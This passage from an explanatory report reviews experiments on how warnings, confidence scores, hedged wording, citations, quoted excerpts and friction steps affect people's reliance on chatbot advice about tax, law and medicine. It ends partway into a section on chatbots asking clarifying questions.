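Tools made specifically for tax have also done badly in tests, though the published results are old. In March 2024, The Washington Post asked the AI assistants in two popular American tax programs 16 questions. TurboTax's assistant gave wrong or unhelpful answers to more than half, and H&R Block's to about 30%. In 2025, the tax software company Column Tax asked general-purpose models to calculate simplified US federal tax returns, and the best model got fewer than a third entirely right. That standard is strict, because one wrong line can make the whole return wrong.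 Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so neither result is a reasonable estimate of how often a model from late 2026 gets taxes wrong.

A better model will not fix every problem found in the tests. It is more likely to apply the correct ISA limit and point out that £25,000 exceeds it, but it cannot account for a second ISA that the user forgot to mention.

### Why losses are hard to count

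There is little data on what happens to people's money after they follow a chatbot's advice. The tests by Which?, The Washington Post and Column Tax involved no households, and the Kenyan trial followed businesses for only two months. A tax mistake may be discovered years later, if ever, and an investment can lose money for reasons unrelated to the advice.

Pearl.com, which sells access to human experts, and Uswitch, a British price-comparison site, have both asked people whether AI advice has cost them money and published the results. Both companies offer an alternative to asking a chatbot, so they benefit if people think that trusting chatbots loses them money. The answers may still be accurate, but the percentages should not be used as rates of loss.

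The method would be flawed even if a neutral organization used it. Suppose 1,000 people buy funds that a chatbot recommended, the market falls, and 200 of them sell at a loss. All 200 could truthfully say they lost money after following AI advice. But if 200 out of 1,000 people with human advisers did the same, the chatbot made no difference to the number who lost money.

Surveys can also miss losses. Someone with £10,000 who follows a chatbot's advice to keep it in an account that pays 1%, when a similar account pays 4%, gives up £300 a year. The balance still rises, so this person would probably tell a survey that the advice had cost nothing. Many of the weaker owners in Kenya might have said the same. Average profits rose during the trial both with and without the adviser, and the researchers found the harm to weaker businesses only by comparing them with similar businesses that had no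 AI.

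## Warnings and confidence displays

The easiest way to prevent such losses is to remind people that the chatbot can be wrong. Many chatbots do this with a general warning that the company writes once to cover every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

The warning is meant to make people more skeptical, so that they check the answer and drop it if they find an error. But right and wrong answers carry the same warning, so it doesn't help people choose which ones to check. If one answer in ten is wrong, the advice about the Saturday worker still has a one in ten chance of being wrong after the shop owner reads the warning next to it.

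A warning can help someone who believed chatbots rarely make mistakes, but that person still needs an effective way to check their answers. In the earlier example, neither searching independently nor consulting a professional was worthwhile for the owner, so an owner who took the warning seriously might sensibly follow the chatbot's advice anyway.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw feedback, labeled as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw the warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

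The paper's title claims more than the trial shows. The team wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so a student who rejected the advice was not avoiding an error. The students also gave the advice an average weight of only 0.15, half the 0.30 found in earlier advice experiments, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from half the odds of changing a diagnosis to more than double. A warning probably adds little for people with some training who already doubt the AI, but a layperson who trusts the chatbot might react differently.

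Even a warning that makes people doubt AI may not change what they believe. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which discrediting AI as a source made people trust it less in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims it had made.

Medical warnings from chatbots have become rarer. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports on a study that put 500 health questions to models from about 15 developers. Only about 1% of the outputs from 2025 included a warning that the chatbot was not qualified to give medical advice. The evidence that general warnings work is weak, so users may not have lost much.

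### A disclaimer, highlighting and an implied answer

The experiment by Bo and colleagues with LSAT questions and jars of beans gives a fuller test, because it measured how people treated right advice as well as wrong advice. The researchers randomly assigned the 400 participants to one of four versions of GPT-4o's advice:

- Plain advice: an answer and an explanation.
- Disclaimer: the same advice, plus a sentence reminding people to verify it because the chatbot might not know their full situation.
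- Highlighting: the same advice, with red behind words to which GPT-4o had given a probability below about 37%, and pink behind words between about 37% and 61%.
- Implied answer: an argument for one of the LSAT options that never stated which one, or a bean estimate without its final calculation.

The table shows how often people switched to the advice when their first answer to an LSAT question differed from it. The last column gives the appropriate reliance ratio, which is 1 when people follow right and wrong advice equally often.

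| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

People followed wrong advice less often with each of the three changes. With highlighting and with implied answers, they also seemed to follow right advice less often, although each of those drops could be due to chance. If the drops are real, they would matter a great deal with a more accurate chatbot. In the earlier example, 90 people see right advice and 10 see wrong advice. At the rates in the table, about 64 of those 100 people would end up with a right answer after plain advice, compared with about 53 after highlighting.

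The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio. This is a little surprising, since it was the same on every answer and asked people to verify the advice even though they were not supposed to consult outside sources. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting the advice. Some people may have reread the argument and noticed a flaw. This is much less likely with a question about employment law than with a logic question, where everything needed to judge the argument is on the page.

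The result is also statistically fragile. Its p-value was 0.04, and the paper makes 12 comparisons of this ratio, three for the LSAT questions and nine for the beans under different definitions of reliance. If none of the changes had any effect, an average of 0.6 comparisons would pass the 5% threshold by chance. None of the changes detectably altered the share of LSAT questions that people finally got right, compared with plain advice.

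None of the changes improved the ratio on the bean task. The implied answer had the largest effect, but it reduced reliance on both helpful and unhelpful advice. Any real movement toward the advice counted as reliance. By that measure, people relied on helpful advice 67% of the time, down from 91%, and on unhelpful advice 57% of the time, down from 85%. They had to do the last step of arithmetic themselves to learn what the AI recommended, and some may have decided it was not worth the trouble.

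People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw the same text without highlighting did, and they said the advice gave them less confidence. If people conclude that a chatbot is bad because it marks uncertain statements, they may switch to one that doesn't.

Each person in the experiment answered only four questions. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will see the same disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore it, as hospital staff do with alarms that are usually false. They suggest varying the disclaimer or showing it only when errors are especially likely. The second option requires estimating which answers are likely to be wrong.

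### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence display is supposed to provide that estimate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three main ways to get a confidence score from a language model.

At each step in writing an answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers can color each one that appears in the answer according to its probability, as Bo and colleagues did for their highlighting.

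They can also ask the model to estimate its confidence, as a percentage for the whole answer or for each step of its reasoning. Or they can ask it the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree.

All three methods can give a wrong answer a high score. A word's probability measures how well it fits the text before it, given the model's training, and a common mistake can fit very well. Many web pages wrongly name elephants as the first non-primates to recognize themselves in a mirror, so a model trained on those pages could give "elephants" a high probability. A true statement can also contain low-probability words because there were several good ways to phrase it. A model's percentage estimate of its own confidence is also generated text, so it can mislead in the same way as a reply to "Are you sure?" Asking repeatedly won't expose a mistake that the model makes every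 time.

A confidence score also depends on what the user typed. A score of 95% could be justified for the typical shop that asks about contractors, but the answer could still be wrong for a particular shop because its owner left out who sets the hours.

Researchers call a confidence score calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers marked "80%" are correct. Calibration alone does not make a display useful. If a chatbot gives 100 answers like the contractor advice, 10 of them wrong, and marks every one "90% confident", the display is perfectly calibrated, but the owner can no more use it to pick which answers to check than they could use a general warning.

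A display could instead mark 80 of the answers as 95% and the other 20 as 70%. It would also be calibrated, but 6 of the 10 errors would be among the 20 answers with the lower score. Having a professional check every answer gained $171 per answer on average, less than the $300 fee. Checking an answer marked 70% gains $533, so hiring the professional makes sense for those answers. The owner would still act on the four wrong answers marked 95%.

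So a confidence display can help even someone who cannot judge the answer, if the scores separate likely errors from the rest and the person has a good way to check the answer. Experiments with real displays show that much can go wrong with both conditions.

### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested displays at three levels of detail. They analyzed responses from 192 people who had a degree and had used chatbots but did not have a medical job. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from answers GPT-4o mini had written in advance, four of which were right and four wrong. People could open links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

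One group saw no confidence information. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw each word shaded in red according to its probability, with a slider to hide the shading on less doubtful words. The fourth saw a diagram linking the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

Shading words made people more likely to give the same answer as the AI (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% in the group without scores). There was no sign that the increase was limited to the AI's right answers. The study does not explain the increase, but people may have taken the unshaded words as approved. If the wrong word in an answer is unshaded and a harmless adjective is red, the display draws attention away from the error.

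The diagram reduced outside checking but did not change how often people agreed with the AI. People who saw the diagram clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. One said they did not check because the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

None of the displays detectably improved accuracy. People got 65.7% of the questions right without scores, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the bar.

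Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without going elsewhere. If so, it might have saved them some effort, since they checked less and were about as accurate. But checking elsewhere may not have helped much on these questions, which the researchers chose partly because search engines could not readily answer them. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right. A display that discourages people from looking could do real harm when a government website plainly answers the question.

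The displays differed in appearance and in how their scores were produced, as well as in level of detail. The shading came from word probabilities and the other scores from the model's own estimates, and a diagram looks very different from a bar. The study therefore can't show that detail alone caused the differences in results. The researchers defend the design as realistic because each level of detail normally comes with its own method. They also deliberately kept scores that were too high on wrong answers, since real models produce them. The scores came from an older, small model, and better scores from a newer model might have helped people more.

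Highlighting did better in an earlier experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, in which people chose a car using an LLM search tool that sometimes gave wrong product information. The researchers color-highlighted parts of the answers according to the model's confidence, and Bo and colleagues report that this reduced overreliance. Highlighting suited the task well because a buyer can easily look up a single highlighted figure, such as a car's cargo space, whereas the error in a bad legal argument may not be in any one word.

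### Hedging in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in its own sentences. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in September 2023 with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. One group saw the answers unchanged. In a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while a third group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI. All four groups could use the internet.

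| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. A further analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that could be due to chance. The first-person hedges had the best result of any display in these experiments, but people who saw them still did no better than people who searched the web without AI.

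The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People in the first-person group were about as accurate when the AI's answer had no hedge (73.6%) as when it had one (75.7%). The hedges therefore seem to have worked much like a good general warning, making people more careful with everything the AI told them. These participants also said they wanted to use the system less.

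Extra care helped because the AI was wrong half the time and people could look for a better answer. With a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten, random hedges would cast doubt on nine right answers for every wrong one. Hedges should be more useful when they match the real chance of error. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which people were better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones when the wording matched the model's measured confidence.

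The exact wording of a confidence statement also affects whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a trivia experiment in which people chose whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up themselves. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those beginning "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages in the paper are all multiples of four, so each may come from only about 25 responses. Even so, the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is large for two phrases that many people would use interchangeably.

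### What people think "confident" means

In the YouGov survey for Warren and colleagues, 79% of respondents rated it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice, 77% about legal matters and 72% about financial planning. The same team then ran a much larger experiment in June 2025 to test the effects of giving people this information.

Each of the 5,151 participants, all US adults who used AI at least monthly, saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer, which was either right or wrong, was about houseplant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some people saw only the answer, and others also saw source icons or a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a cautious sentence. The researchers varied the confidence level independently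 of whether the answer was right.

People shown a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those shown a sign of low confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. An arbitrary label therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects were small, and people were generally poor at spotting the errors.

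The experiment measured opinions rather than decisions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have taken the wrong dose. The type of indicator stopped affecting trust once the researchers told people whether the answer was right, but non-experts often never find that out.

Interviews that Warren and colleagues held with eight chatbot users in March 2025 suggest another problem, which is that people disagree about what a confidence score measures. Suppose the contractor advice is marked "85% confident". The owner could reasonably read this in several ways:

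- There is an 85% chance that the answer is right.
- About 85% of the statements in the answer are right.
- The answer matches its source to that degree.
- The chatbot has already checked the answer.

All of these readings came up in the interviews, and several people switched between them without noticing. The readings lead to different actions. Someone who sees a 15% chance of being wrong about the worker's status might call an accountant, but someone who thinks most of the details are right might sign the contract and expect a small correction later.

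Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but a percentage that people misread can be worse than a vague label. A short explanation beside the score would help, such as "About 15 of every 100 answers with this score are wrong," though neither the interviews nor the experiment tested this.

### Warnings about known weaknesses

A developer could tell people which kinds of answers the system often gets wrong, instead of scoring each answer. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people recruited online, 25 for each version of each task. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. The AI was a simulated classifier, not a chatbot.

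Everyone who had the AI was told that it was 90% accurate. Each person judged 30 items, and on 20 of them the AI was right 95% of the time. The other ten were of two kinds, and the AI was right only 40% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. In one version, a note with each of those ten items showed how often the AI failed on that kind.

People with the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate than people with no AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI without the notes, the comparison that shows what the notes added. These results are weaker than Blanchard and colleagues suggest when they say that such descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across the three tasks. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate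 benefit.

The notes clearly helped with one kind of item, two species of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who had the AI without notes did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the notes removed this disadvantage. Most people could see the difference between the species once they knew to look.

People who read a note warning that the AI was often wrong on reviews with more than three exclamation marks were not detectably more accurate on those reviews than people without the note. The AI was right on only 20% of them. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who read the note could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

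Non-experts with a legal or medical question are more often like the people judging reviews than those looking at woodpeckers. Learning that a chatbot often gets employment status wrong doesn't tell the shop owner the right answer, and there may be more than two possibilities. But the owner can pay for advice, whereas participants in the experiment had nobody to ask. Like a good confidence score, a targeted warning could help the owner decide when the risk of error is high enough to justify the fee. No experiment described here tested this.

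The most useful warning for the owner would include the missing fact: "This answer is often wrong if you set the worker's hours." The owner would immediately see that it applies. But to write it, the developer would have to know how the chatbot tends to fail on this question in this jurisdiction, and retest the chatbot whenever the model or the law changed.

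## Showing where an answer comes from

A developer who cannot predict how a chatbot will go wrong can still show people where its answers come from, so that they can look for mistakes themselves. A provenance display does this with links, citations or excerpts. Beside the claim that a signed contract makes the Saturday worker a contractor, the shop owner might find any of these:

- A mention of authority: the words "according to the tax authority", with no source.
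- A link: a web address or a bracketed number.
- A working link: one that opens a real page.
- A supporting source: a page that confirms the claim.

The claim is false, so an accurate page about employment status would contradict it, and an owner who read the page might notice. But until someone clicks it, a bracketed number looks the same whether the linked page supports the claim, contradicts it or does not exist.

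### Mentions, links and supporting sources

In the saved conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of answers mentioned an authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Answers that mentioned an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

Links missing from the records probably explain part of this gap. For example, Perplexity, an AI search engine, cites its sources, but only 0.5% of its saved answers contain a written web address.

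Other evidence suggests that links are common, at least for factual questions. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine chatbots 30 questions in July 2025 and collected 1,517 references. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per answer, and DeepSeek averaged 2.1.

A reference to a respected source may still be useless. Ouyang and Narechania scored nine chatbots' references from 1 to 4 on five qualities. Qwen's references ranked second for authority (3.22) but last for relevance (2.03) and accuracy (2.27). A reference to a nonexistent page got the lowest score for relevance and accuracy but could still score well for authority. The scores depend heavily on one researcher's judgment, and they rate the sources themselves, not whether each source supports the sentence that cites it.

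### What references do to trust

People tend to trust an answer more when it has references, even bad ones. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI search summaries on nine topics, such as inflation, gun control and adult vaccines. Adding references raised people's trust in the text and their willingness to share it. The increase did not detectably differ between valid references and broken or invented ones. It was larger among people without a college degree.

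In the experiment, people gave invented references as much credit as real ones. The text was the same whichever references came with it, so the experiment does not show that bad references made people believe false statements. The effect was clear for inflation, policing and jobs lost to AI, but not for vaccines, healthcare or taxes, which are closer to the subjects non-experts want advice on.

Li and Aral also tested highlighting that showed how confident the AI was. Trust fell when only low-confidence passages were highlighted, in orange, and fell less when high-confidence passages were also highlighted, in green. Li and Aral conclude that showing confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low. But no participant saw only green highlighting, so the effect of showing high confidence alone is unknown. These results give a company that wants people to trust its chatbot more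 reason to add references than to mark doubtful passages, whether or not the references are good.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT-4 ten questions of their own in March 2024. Each person's answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant citations, and others got citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

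The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. By its estimates, a citation added 0.39 points and making it random took away 0.27. The remaining rise of about 0.13 could be due to chance. Few people knew that the citations were random, because each appeared as a bracketed number and showed its web address only when someone moved the mouse over it. People did this for fewer than 10% of the answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people like to see a citation than that they accept an irrelevant source after looking at it.

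People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. This does not show that checking caused the distrust, because people chose which citations to check. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason both to check its source and to give it a low rating, as Ding and colleagues' own theory predicts. Trust in later answers did not fall after a check, even when the citation was random. To learn how checking affects trust, researchers would need to randomly assign who checks.

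People may also feel able to evaluate an answer when they cannot. In the large experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants saw only a screenshot, so they could not open any sources. They still rated the version with source icons and a sentence about the evidence highest for giving them enough information to judge its accuracy, though the differences were small. One of the team's interviewees said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

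### How often people open the sources

Ouyang and Narechania also asked 12 undergraduates to use the nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate, without telling them to look at the references. The students checked ChatGPT's references the most, but even there they hovered over only about 22% and clicked on about 12%. Their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for chatbots with poor references.

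These figures are rough because the group was small. A low click rate per reference is also less worrying when an answer has many references. If ChatGPT gave these students its usual 9.5 references per answer, a 12% click rate would mean about one click per answer, and one good source can be enough. The satisfaction scores are more worrying because they suggest that a company could not rely on complaints to learn that its references were bad.

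### When sources improve decisions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the hedging experiment, measured people's decisions and found that sources can help. In August 2024, 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of these answers were wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links, from Perplexity, all led to real, relevant pages. Participants could open them but not search elsewhere.

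The first two columns of figures show how often people gave the same answer as the AI. The last two show the share of questions they would get right with an AI of the stated accuracy, if their behavior stayed the same.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct, AI right 50% of the time | Correct, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
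| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources alone made people follow fewer wrong answers and somewhat more right ones. Explanations made people follow both kinds more often. (People followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

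Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so in practice sources would be added to an explanation. Adding them reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about 6 percentage points compared with an explanation alone. Explanations with sources would still do best with an AI that is right nine times in ten, because explanations persuade people to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected.

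Some of the wrong explanations contained contradictions. In the Brazil example, the AI answered yes but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at roughly half. People followed 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent.

#### Why the trust studies look different

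Kim and colleagues' results conflict with the trust studies less than they seem to. The trust studies, by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues, measured what people thought of an answer, while Kim and colleagues also measured whether people adopted it. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three experiments. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong, adding sources to a bare answer led people to reject it more often, but it also raised their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. They also thought the AI had justified its answer better.

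The benefit was also greater for people who opened the sources. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click, and 19.5% when there were no links. Those who clicked may have been more careful in general, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and those who did still got most of these questions wrong.

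The overall effect of links therefore depends partly on how many people open them. If a quarter of people open a link and become 20 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong answer, the benefit disappears if seeing the link makes everyone else 7 points more likely to follow one. That did not happen in this experiment, but it could with worse sources. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that AI search engines often made statements their sources did not support.

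### Putting the evidence beside the answer

A display can quote the relevant passage next to the claim so that people don't have to click through to the source. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred this to a bare link because it took less work and showed exactly which words the answer drew on. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues similarly argue that sources help by reducing the effort of checking. As in the earlier example, though, an easier check helps the owner only if it also makes the error easier to recognize.

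*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested excerpts by asking 162 members of the US public to judge AI answers about three popular science articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Canada. One group had the full article, another had three excerpts from it, and a third had an explanation by a second AI. The last two columns are estimates based on the groups' published averages.

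| Shown with the answer | Average time | Judged correctly | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three excerpts | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | about 84% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | about 98% | about 60% |

The excerpts saved time without a detectable loss of accuracy. The explanations saved more time, but people who read them missed most of the errors. This was a harsh test of AI explanations, because the researchers told the second AI to justify the answer but told participants that it would check the answer. An AI that argued both for and against the answer might have done better.

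People caught far more errors with excerpts than Kim and colleagues' participants did with links. One reason is that the excerpt study's analysis largely left out people who had not opened the material, so its result mostly describes people who looked. The errors, such as confusing Scotland with Canada, were also easy to recognize.

Excerpts can mislead by leaving things out. Irons and colleagues' software picked the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. For the contractor advice, a similar method might quote a line about contractors sending invoices and omit a later paragraph about who controls the work. When answers summarized several parts of an article, people who saw excerpts seemed to do worse than those who saw the full text, but the difference could be due to chance.

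#### Attribution gradients

A more ambitious design also shows evidence against a claim. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for AI answers about scientific research. When a reader clicks a sentence, the tool splits it into separate claims. When the reader chooses a claim, the tool counts the passages that support or contradict it across all the sources the answer cites. The count separates a source's own findings from its reports of other people's work. The reader can read the passages, open the paper at the right place with a short explanation beside it, or follow a second-hand report to the original study.

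The team tested it with 15 doctoral, medical and master's students. Each had ten minutes to review the evidence for one claim, then rewrote the claim from memory to fit that evidence. They did this once with the gradient and once, for a different claim, with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. An outside grader who did not know which tool each student had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 with the gradient and 2.87 with the chatbot. With the gradient, students also correctly answered 51.3% of questions about what they had read, compared with 17.3% without it. These questions favored the gradient because the team chose them from passages it displayed.

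This is promising evidence that a better display can help trained readers understand a disputed claim. It is weaker evidence that one would help a business owner, who may not spend ten minutes on one sentence and may never have read a scientific paper. The tool was also too slow for an ordinary chatbot, and the team had to find some of the papers by hand. Because the tool searches only the sources the answer cites, it will miss contrary evidence if those sources are one-sided.

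### Reading a statute or a medical paper

None of these experiments on sources tested whether a non-expert can judge a statute or a medical paper after opening it. Irons and colleagues used articles for general readers, Kim and colleagues used trivia, and Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited people with academic training.

People can catch some errors in technical answers without training. For example, someone who opened the official instructions for the blood pressure drug in Warren and colleagues' experiment could see that the chatbot had given the wrong starting dose. The shop owner can also see whether a page about employment law covers the right country.

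Other errors are harder to see because the source is real and the quotation accurate. An answer may quote a statute's definition of an employee but omit exceptions listed in another section, or a later court ruling that changed how the definition applies. It may cite a medical paper showing that a drug worked, but in patients much younger than the reader. If four websites support treating a worker as a contractor and one court ruling contradicts them, the business owner needs to know that the ruling matters more, which counting the passages on each side would not show.

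The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, in which people without medical jobs answered medical questions, also suggests that checking the right answers may not be enough to improve accuracy. People who saw the diagram of the AI's arguments made about twice as many web searches when the AI was wrong as when it was right, and were more likely to click its links. Yet they were no more accurate than people who saw no confidence scores, whose checking showed no such pattern. The people who saw the diagram may have struggled to use what they found, but they also checked less overall, which could have cancelled out the benefit of checking the right answers.

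Laypeople can still learn a lot from medical sources written for them. In the earlier hedging experiment, people who searched the web without AI got 74% of yes-or-no medical questions right. For the shop owner, an official guide in plain language is therefore probably more useful than a link to the statute, even though the statute has more legal authority. If the guide lists "the business sets the hours" as a sign of employment, the owner can compare that with the Saturday shift. The owner will still need someone who knows how courts weigh the signs if they conflict.

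## Friction, questions and training

A source can help only people who open it, and many don't. Friction instead adds a deliberate step that slows people down or makes them think before they can accept an answer. People who have already formed their own judgment can compare it with the AI's answer and may notice a conflict.

For the shop owner with the Saturday worker, the step could take several forms:

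- Answering first: the owner says whether the worker can be a contractor, and why, before the chatbot replies.
- Waiting: the chatbot holds its answer back for half a minute.
- Asking for the advice: the answer stays hidden until the owner clicks a button.
- Confirming: before drafting the contract, the chatbot asks the owner to confirm that the worker chooses the hours.

A confirmation like this could help an owner who knows no employment law, because the owner knows the fact they are asked to confirm. None of the experiments below tested this kind of confirmation.

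### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor.

People had to choose which ingredient to remove. A simulated AI, not a language model, suggested the right one 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. The table shows how well people chose. Its second row is an estimate from the published averages.

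| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pick, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right pick when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Right pick when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong pick | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Friction restored almost half of the accuracy that people had lost to wrong advice, and its three forms worked about equally well. But it did not detectably improve accuracy across all meals, apparently because people also used right advice slightly less. That small drop could be due to chance. If it is real, then with an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would make the right pick for about 63% of meals with friction and 66% without it.

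People found the designs with friction more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a correlation, and the average differences in liking and trust between designs with and without friction could have been due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that friction mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In the half of the sample with more of this trait, the share who followed the AI's wrong pick fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. However, right picks rose by similar amounts in the two halves, 21 and 17 percentage points. The halves differed more clearly when people also had to choose the best replacement. Only those who enjoy effortful thinking detectably improved on that task, from 2% to 11%.

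### Friction with language models

Later experiments with language models have had less success. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied the plans that AI tools often show for longer jobs. In July and August 2025, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

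After giving a first opinion, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant for missed errors. No group did detectably better than the control group, either at catching errors or at accepting sound plans. The paper's claim that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance therefore rests on a comparison with the what-if question, which is another kind of friction. A further analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks gives the assumptions group lower accuracy than the control group. The paper describes that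 analysis as consistent with the main results, so the labels in the analysis may be reversed.

Participants nevertheless rated the what-if question more helpful. A company that asks users which kind of friction they find useful could therefore choose the wrong one.

Requiring people to ask for advice also seems to be a weak form of friction. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the model answered only if people chose to ask it, but they asked on most questions and followed answers it had made up.

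Taking longer to decide may make people reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year school students in Estonia eight math puzzles with answers from GPT-4o, half of them wrong. Students who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. These are correlations in a very small sample, but the implied answers that Bo and colleagues tested had a similar effect on estimates of beans.

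### When the chatbot asks the questions

Chatbots increasingly ask a question or two before they answer. These questions are meant to improve the answer, but they also interrupt the user. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect the user's own checking.

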